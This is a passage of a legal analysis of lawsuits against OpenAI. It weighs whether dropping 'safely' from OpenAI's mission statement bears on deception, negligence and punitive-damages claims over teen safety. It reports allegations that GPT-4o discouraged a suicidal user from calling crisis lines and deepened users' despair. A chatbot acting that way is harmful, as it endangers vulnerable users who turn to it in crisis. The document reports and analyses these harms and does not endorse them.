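Florida has some evidence about OpenAI's real priorities. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on catastrophic risk, told the board that the company was putting "product and revenue above all else", with alignment and safety third. OpenAI had also promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Uthmeier alleges that it received 1% to 2%. The lawyers date the pledge to 2022, though OpenAI announced it in July 2023.

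A court could check whether OpenAI kept the computing pledge, because the pledge contains a number. But Florida does not list it among the deceptive representations, and it would be hard to argue that people subscribed to ChatGPT because of it. Both items come from a New Yorker article based partly on unnamed sources. They suggest that OpenAI gave safety less weight than it claimed but, like much of the staff criticism in the Raines' complaint, they do not show how the company treated the safety of teenagers.

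The fraud count is harder to prove than the deception count. Under Florida's trade practices law, a statement is deceptive if it was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and state courts have not required proof that a particular consumer relied on it. Fraud requires a false statement of material fact, knowledge that it was false, an intention to induce someone to act on it, and injury to someone who did, as Florida's Supreme Court set out in *Butler v. Yusem* (2010). Uthmeier pleads that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but proving only that it should have known would show carelessness rather than fraud.

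Uthmeier wants an injunction, damages (including punitive damages) and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the trade practices law. The case appears to be at an early stage. Smalley mentioned the filing in November 2026 but no ruling.

Other governments have followed Florida. British Columbia sued in September 2026, and on 14 October eight states filed separate suits in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), and some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot coaches people to kill themselves, in a statement quoted in Platformer's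 *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

This approach has worked for the states before. According to Platformer, they won $942 million from Meta under consumer protection law. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, noted that Meta had since agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. OpenAI replied to the eight states that "no system can be perfect" and that its protections for young users lead the industry.

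### Where courts draw the line

Courts call vague praise "puffery" and ordinarily refuse to treat it as deception, on the theory that reasonable people do not rely on it, but a specific claim that someone could test can count as deceptive. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), the Ninth Circuit applied this distinction to a single advertising campaign for grass seed. It considered the slogan "Less is More" puffery, but not the claim "50% Less Mowing".

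A safety claim can be factual even if it contains no number. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), a 13-year-old suffered brain damage when the ball on a golf training device struck his head. The packaging carried the words "COMPLETELY SAFE BALL WILL NOT HIT PLAYER". The California Supreme Court held that this statement described a characteristic of the product and was not merely the seller's opinion.

Courts usually don't hold companies liable for statements of corporate values. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive broke the company's ethics code, shareholders argued that publishing the code had misled them. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2017, reasoning that such a code expresses aspirations and does not guarantee that everyone will meet them. That was a securities case, but the reasoning fits a mission statement well.

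| OpenAI's words | Where they appeared | What could prove them false | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Tax returns for 2022 and 2023 | Very little, since they state a goal | Aspiration |
| "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Tax return for 2024; OpenAI's website | Even less, since they give no standard of safety | Aspiration |
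| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | A LinkedIn post that Florida quotes | A test of the protections a teenager gets without changing any settings | Probably a factual claim |

The old mission is slightly closer to a factual claim than the new one. "Safely" names a quality that OpenAI's technology could lack, and the same mission statement included a promise to "responsibly deploy" it. The new mission is vaguer because OpenAI could still be trying to make AGI benefit humanity even if its chatbot harmed many people. But neither "safely" nor "responsibly" sets a standard, and few ChatGPT users read the tax returns where OpenAI states its mission.

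The phrase "core to our mission" is more specific than the mission itself but less specific than the claim about teenagers. On its own, it is something almost any company might write. Florida's best argument is about context. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that "nutritious" might be puffery on its own, but still considered it alongside the pictures of fruit and other claims on a package of children's snacks. Florida could similarly argue that a parent who reads that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe will take OpenAI's statement about its mission as further reassurance. The statement would then add to a deception that rests on the more specific claim.

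That claim is less absolute than the golf company's, because OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT "helps" keep teenagers safe, which allows for some failures. The words "by default" are harder to defend. Uthmeier alleges that the free version does not check ages and that parental controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts. If he is right, a teenager whose parents do nothing gets neither protection. OpenAI could respond that the model itself handles dangerous subjects carefully for every user. The company introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, but a court would have to judge the earlier claim by how ChatGPT worked at the time.

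## How a mission statement could be used in a product-safety case

Florida can argue that OpenAI's statements about its mission were themselves deceptive. The families suing over ChatGPT mostly bring injury claims, in which a promise about safety can at most serve as evidence on another issue. How much the mission could help them depends on the claim, because jurors must decide a different question for each.

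### Strict liability

California judges usually instruct jurors from a standard set of civil instructions (CACI). Under the instruction for the consumer-expectations test, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), jurors consider what an ordinary consumer would have expected, not what the injured person expected. The plaintiff's listed evidence covers how the person used the product, how the injury happened and the product's "objective features", but not what the maker hoped to achieve.

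Advertising can shape what ordinary consumers expect of a chatbot, but few of them read a charity's tax return.

Under the risk-benefit test, OpenAI's deleted phrase about financial return is slightly relevant to the cost of a safer design. If OpenAI argued that having staff review dangerous chats was too expensive, the families could reply that it had described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That would embarrass OpenAI, but jurors would still have to weigh the actual cost of the review.

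### Negligence and a company's own rules

A company's own words can matter more in a negligence claim, because jurors must decide what a reasonably careful company would have done. The leading California case arose from a crash on 22 January 1962, when Abraham Weber, a Los Angeles police officer driving to a suspected bank robbery with his siren on, collided with Arthur Dillenbeck's car at an intersection. Witnesses testified that the light was green for Dillenbeck, who died two days later.

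His wife and son wanted the jury to see the police department's training bulletins. One advised officers to slow to about 15 miles an hour when going against a signal at a blind intersection. The trial judge kept the bulletins out, and the jury found for the city by ten votes to two.

A majority of California's Supreme Court reversed that result in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), in an opinion by Justice Tobriner. He reasoned that an employer's safety rule reflects an informed judgment about which precautions are practical, so it is evidence of what due care requires. He added that an employee's breach of such a rule is some evidence of carelessness.

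The city objected that the bulletins were guidance, not rules. Tobriner answered that guidance counts if it gives a "specific indication" of how the employer reconciled safety with efficiency. It can leave room for judgment, as in an earlier case where a railway told its drivers to slow down a "sufficient" distance before a crossing. Two justices dissented, arguing that the majority had taken sentences from what were really lectures.

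OpenAI's old mission does not meet even this generous test. An engineer who reads that OpenAI should build AI that "safely benefits humanity" does not learn how long to test a model or when ChatGPT should stop answering. The clause about financial return comes closer because it ranks one consideration below another, but it does not connect that ranking with any precaution.

Federal judges have made a similar distinction in railway cases. A federal appeals court ruled in 1995 that jurors should consider only "specific, objective safety rules". The judge in *Miller v. BNSF Railway Company* applied that limit to rules a worker had allegedly broken, but he declined to exclude all evidence of the railway's looser "empowerment" rules. Some judges might therefore admit evidence of a general aim, but it would not give jurors a standard to apply.

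The Model Spec and the guidelines that preceded it are much closer to the police bulletins. In the 2022 guideline that Edelson PC quotes in the Raine case, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse certain requests about self-harm. In later versions, it told ChatGPT to stay in the conversation. Each version reflects a decision about how much usefulness to give up for safety. The point about employees fits less well because ChatGPT is not an employee, but it would apply to OpenAI's staff if they skipped a safety review that the company's procedures required.

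OpenAI could reply that it had replaced the 2022 guideline before Adam Raine died. It would probably have to raise that point itself, because Tobriner wrote in a footnote in *Dillenbeck* that the city would have had to raise any claim that its bulletins were out of date. But he also let employers explain that they wrote a rule from "an excess of caution" and not because due care required it. Altman came close to that explanation in October 2025, when he wrote that tighter restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many people.

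### Failure to warn

In a failure-to-warn claim, jurors must decide what OpenAI knew or could have known. For strict liability, the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) quote a decision that holds a manufacturer to an expert's knowledge of its field. Under that standard, OpenAI could not excuse itself by showing that its staff had missed the research. For negligence, jurors using the Judicial Council's verdict form, *CACI No. VF-1205. Products Liability* (2023), decide instead what the company knew or reasonably should have known.

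A company that sets out to build AI "safely" presumably thinks AI can be dangerous, but that belief is too general to establish that OpenAI knew about the danger alleged in these suits. OpenAI's early statements on safety mostly concerned AGI, and worrying about a future AGI is different from knowing that a chatbot's agreement could deepen a user's despair. Allan Brooks's 2025 emails to OpenAI are far better evidence of knowledge, because they described the problem and a person replied to them.

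The plaintiff must also show that ordinary consumers would not have recognised the danger, and reassuring advertising can help explain why. Advertising can also make a warning ineffective. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), California's Supreme Court allowed a jury to find a drug company liable despite its printed warnings, because its sales campaign had encouraged doctors to overlook them. The families could make a similar argument about OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT had built-in safeguards, but not about a mission statement in a tax return that users never saw.

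### The charity as a defendant

The mission is most useful for explaining why the families are suing the OpenAI Foundation. A parent organisation is not liable for a subsidiary's product just because it owns or controls the subsidiary. The families need to identify something the Foundation itself did, and most of the complaints that address this cite its "safety mission".

The nearest legal theory is negligent undertaking, under which someone who takes on a task to protect others must perform it carefully. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which part-owned the implants' maker and had tested silicone compounds for it. The California Supreme Court held that this research was not an undertaking to make the implants safe. OpenAI's mission statement fits the theory poorly, because writing a mission statement is a much smaller step than testing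 the material.

The families would do better to rely on the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the charity's board that has had authority over releases since September 2024. If the committee approved the February 2025 Model Spec or the expanded memory feature that April, the charity took part in the design decisions at issue. If the committee never considered them, the families could argue that the charity took on a safety task and neglected it.

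### Punitive damages

Evidence of a company's priorities matters most to punitive damages. If OpenAI did not intend to injure anyone, proving malice under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3294* requires showing both that it consciously disregarded users' safety and that its conduct was "despicable". The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* quote a 1994 California Supreme Court decision that treats despicable conduct as a separate requirement.

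The best-known California example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981). A 13-year-old boy suffered severe burns when the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto ruptured in a crash. An appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages because Ford's managers had seen crash tests that exposed the danger, knew of inexpensive fixes and sold the car without them. The plaintiffs proved Ford's priorities through its decision about a known defect, without needing a statement of corporate purpose.

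The ChatGPT families have to connect such a decision to someone senior. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3947. Punitive Damages* covers trials where the plaintiff sues both a company and an individual, as these families are suing OpenAI and Altman. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), California's Supreme Court limited the "managing agents" whose malice counts against a company to people with real authority over corporate policy. That could be a problem for claims based on the Model Spec, unless the families can show that someone with that authority approved the relevant rules.

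Altman is clearly senior enough, but the families would still have to show that the staff he allegedly overruled had warned him about harm to distressed users, not just about catastrophic risks.

The instruction also allows punitive damages against a company if a director or officer knew in advance that an employee was unfit and employed that person with a knowing disregard for others' safety. The families do not appear to have noticed this option. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, six months before the launch of GPT-4o. Former directors testified about their doubts at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit, and one of them, Helen Toner, said Altman had not given the board complete information about safety risks.

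That testimony appears in a complaint that Susman Godfrey, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center (2026) wrote for Kristie Carrier, whose daughter died in July 2025. But the lawyers plead only conscious disregard and do not argue that the board knew Altman was unfit. To argue that, they would need a director who knew of the concerns and was still on the board when Altman returned. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, did stay on the board, but the lawyers undercut themselves by wrongly writing that every director who had tried to hold Altman accountable was removed. They would also have to show that a lack of candour with the board made Altman unfit in a way that endangered users.

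The allegations in later suits are closer to the evidence in *Grimshaw*. In September 2026, victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting alleged that OpenAI's public relations officials, including its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had overruled the safety team's recommendation to report the shooter's account to the authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the claims false and said they named people who were not involved. If the allegation is true, a senior official knew of a specific danger and chose to do nothing, which no version of the mission could prove.

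### What a judge would let the jury hear

The judge would have to admit the mission statement as evidence before jurors could consider it. In California, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to prove or disprove a disputed fact that matters to the case. A general statement of purpose might meet that low standard on punitive damages, where the state of mind of OpenAI's leaders is in dispute. It would be harder to show that the statement is relevant to whether GPT-4o was defective.

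The hearsay rule normally excludes out-of-court statements offered as proof that they are true, but it has an exception for a party's own statements when the other side offers them. Tobriner allowed the police bulletins into evidence on this basis, as an implied admission by the city. The same exception would cover the tax return, at least against the charity, which filed it, and Altman, who signed it. The families would need to show more to use the return against OpenAI Group, a separate company, but OpenAI Group has published the same short mission as its own.

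OpenAI could not use the exception to present its own mission as proof that it cared about safety. But if the families showed jurors part of a document, section 356 of the Evidence Code would let OpenAI introduce the document's other passages on the same subject.

California also restricts character evidence, including evidence about a company's character. The families could use the mission to show motive or knowledge, but not to argue that OpenAI tends to neglect safety and therefore must have neglected it with GPT-4o. Their lawyers would have to keep to that distinction, which is difficult when a complaint accuses the charity of having "betrayed" a safety mission.

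Under section 352 of the Evidence Code, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the risk of undue prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. A similar rule, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2016) in a drug case, applies in federal court, where Soelberg's estate is suing. Evidence that OpenAI removed "safely" carries an obvious risk of this kind, because jurors might punish the company for appearing to renounce safety without deciding whether its product hurt anyone.

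Federal rulings in other injury cases suggest how a judge might limit the use of a mission statement. In *Locke v. Swift Transportation Company of Arizona, LLC et al* (2019), a suit against a trucking company, a federal judge in the Western District of Kentucky let the plaintiff refer to the company's safety rules but warned both sides against replacing the legal standard of care with appeals to emotion. In litigation over C. R. Bard's medical devices, a federal judge in the Southern District of Ohio granted only part of a request to exclude evidence about corporate intent, motives and ethics. The plaintiff had conceded that expert witnesses could not testify about what the company intended.

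Experts in the ChatGPT cases might likewise not be allowed to tell jurors what the deletion reveals about OpenAI's motives. Ebrahim is interpreting the deletion from outside the company, so he would face the same objection if he testified.

To keep jurors focused on conduct, section 3295 of the Civil Code also lets a defendant have evidence of its wealth and profits withheld until jurors have found the defendant liable and guilty of malice, oppression or fraud. The Raine and Carrier complaints both stress that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion after it launched GPT-4o. OpenAI could probably keep those figures out of the first phase of a trial.

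### The November 2025 return in the Raine case

When Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, OpenAI's most recent tax return still had "safely" in the mission. On 17 November, 12 weeks after Adam's parents sued, Altman signed the return that omitted the word.

The Raines' best argument would start with the year OpenAI's return covers, 2024, when the company launched GPT-4o after what the family describes as a week of safety testing. Altman, whom they accuse of overruling the safety staff, signed the return. They could argue that it reflects priorities he followed in May 2024 and still held 18 months later. This argument would not require them to show that the new wording harmed Adam. People's later words can be evidence of what they thought earlier, and the family must prove a senior officer's state of mind to win punitive damages.

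OpenAI would answer that wording from November cannot have caused a death in April. It would add that the sentence dates from 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT existed, so using it again shows no change of mind about GPT-4o. Section 356 would also let OpenAI show jurors another passage on the same page, which gives the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity" as a reason for creating a safety committee. Jurors who saw the whole page might give the missing word little weight.

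OpenAI is clearly right about causation, so the defect, negligence and warning claims cannot be based on the deletion. The argument about Altman's state of mind does not depend on causation, but the age of the wording largely undermines it. OpenAI used the same wording while it was also promising safety, so the wording is poor evidence that the company had stopped caring about safety.

The Raines could instead cite the deleted clause about financial return, which is more relevant to OpenAI's priorities than "safely" is. But OpenAI dropped the clause just after its October 2025 restructuring, so the most likely reason is the restructuring, not the launch of GPT-4o. A tax return covering 2024 can still describe the mission as it stood on the day Altman signed it.

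OpenAI has the stronger argument here, and a judge could reasonably exclude the tax return under section 352. The rule on later repairs, section 1151 in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code* (2025), would not justify excluding it, because that rule covers precautions and removing a word about safety would not normally count as one.

The deletion could still help the Raines before trial. California lets parties request documents that may lead to admissible evidence, even if the documents themselves are not admissible. The Raines could ask for drafts of the return and emails about the change. If someone at OpenAI had written that "safely" was a legal risk because of what the company knew about ChatGPT, that message would be much stronger evidence than the edit. OpenAI would probably object that conversations with its lawyers are confidential. The drafts may also show only that an accountant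 copied a sentence from the website.

The timing would be more favorable for Mathias Habib's family, because he died in April 2026, five months after Altman signed the return. They could use the deletion as evidence of OpenAI's priorities before his death. But the mission sentence would still be eight years old, and it would still not address how ChatGPT should treat a 15-year-old.

### Complaints filed since the deletion became news

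As of early December 2026, no public complaint, motion or ruling appears to cite the deletion. One of the dozens of suits now in several courts could mention it in passing, but the deletion has not become a recognisable argument in the litigation.

Carrier's complaint is a good test because her lawyers filed it on 11 June 2026, four months after the press reports. Her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on 2 July 2025 after months of confiding in GPT-4o. According to the complaint, Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times. In March 2024, before GPT-4o's release, ChatGPT urged her to contact a helpline and someone she trusted. The day before she died, after she objected to crisis lines, GPT-4o told her that calling one could "feel downright dangerous" and that it would not press her to call.

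The contrast supports the claim that a design change mattered, but the lawyers acknowledge that GPT-4o was still giving appropriate replies in January 2025. As in the November 2025 suits, the spring 2025 updates seem to explain the later change in its replies better than GPT-4o's launch does.

The lawyers present the mission much as the Raines did, as a "safety mission" that the charity set and then betrayed. They say statements such as "benefits all of humanity" were promises made to win public trust, "not mere marketing slogans". They allege that OpenAI "abandoned its nonprofit mission" in 2019, although several of them had written in November 2025 that Altman preserved the mission in 2019. The lawyers do not mention the tax returns.

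The Carrier complaint does draw on the fight over the mission, because much of its new evidence about Altman comes from testimony at Musk's trial. Carrier's lawyers cite news reports of that testimony, which would not be enough in court, so they would have to call the witnesses or question them under oath before trial. If a witness was unavailable, they might be able to use the transcript, because OpenAI was a party to Musk's case and could cross-examine the witness there.

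Other recent plaintiffs have also used the older wording or ignored the mission. The Florida Attorney General repeats the phrase about the charity's "safety mission" to explain why Florida's courts have jurisdiction over the charity. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits open their November complaint with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, not with OpenAI's mission. The eight states that sued in October share lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix noted, so all eight suits probably treat the mission the same way.

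The families' lawyers have a good reason not to cite the deletion. The Raine and Carrier complaints, among others, quote "benefits all of humanity", the part of the mission OpenAI kept, as its original promise of safety. To use the deletion, the lawyers would have to argue that the sentence they quote as a safety promise also proves that OpenAI abandoned safety.

### Whether dropping the word protects OpenAI

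The deletion could help OpenAI slightly with claims of deception, because its mission statement now promises less. Private plaintiffs who sue a company under the Unfair Competition Law for misleading them must also show that they relied on what it said, as California's Supreme Court confirmed in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009). The court did not make smokers identify particular advertisements, because the tobacco companies had run a decades-long campaign. Someone who subscribed to ChatGPT in 2026 would struggle to claim to have relied on a word that OpenAI had already dropped from its latest return.

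Removing "safely" gives OpenAI little legal benefit, because courts would probably have treated the word as an aspiration anyway. OpenAI could also stop making more specific claims, such as the one about keeping teenagers safe by default, but parents and schools might then hesitate to let children use ChatGPT.

Removing "safely" would not change OpenAI's duty of care, because that duty never came from the mission. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Judges deciding whether to make an exception follow *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) and consider factors such as how foreseeable the harm was and how closely the defendant's conduct was connected with it. A company cannot get an exception by describing its purpose more modestly.

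OpenAI also can't avoid strict liability by removing "safely" from its mission statement. In *Soule v. General Motors*, which the Judicial Council of California quotes in its notes, the state's Supreme Court traced the consumer-expectations test to warranty law, under which putting a product on the market implies that it will "safely do the jobs for which it was built". If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI makes that implied promise whenever it supplies ChatGPT, regardless of how its tax return words the mission.

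California law now also bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Carrier's lawyers quote this rule, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Alice Carrier died before it took effect in January 2026, so OpenAI may dispute whether it covers her case.
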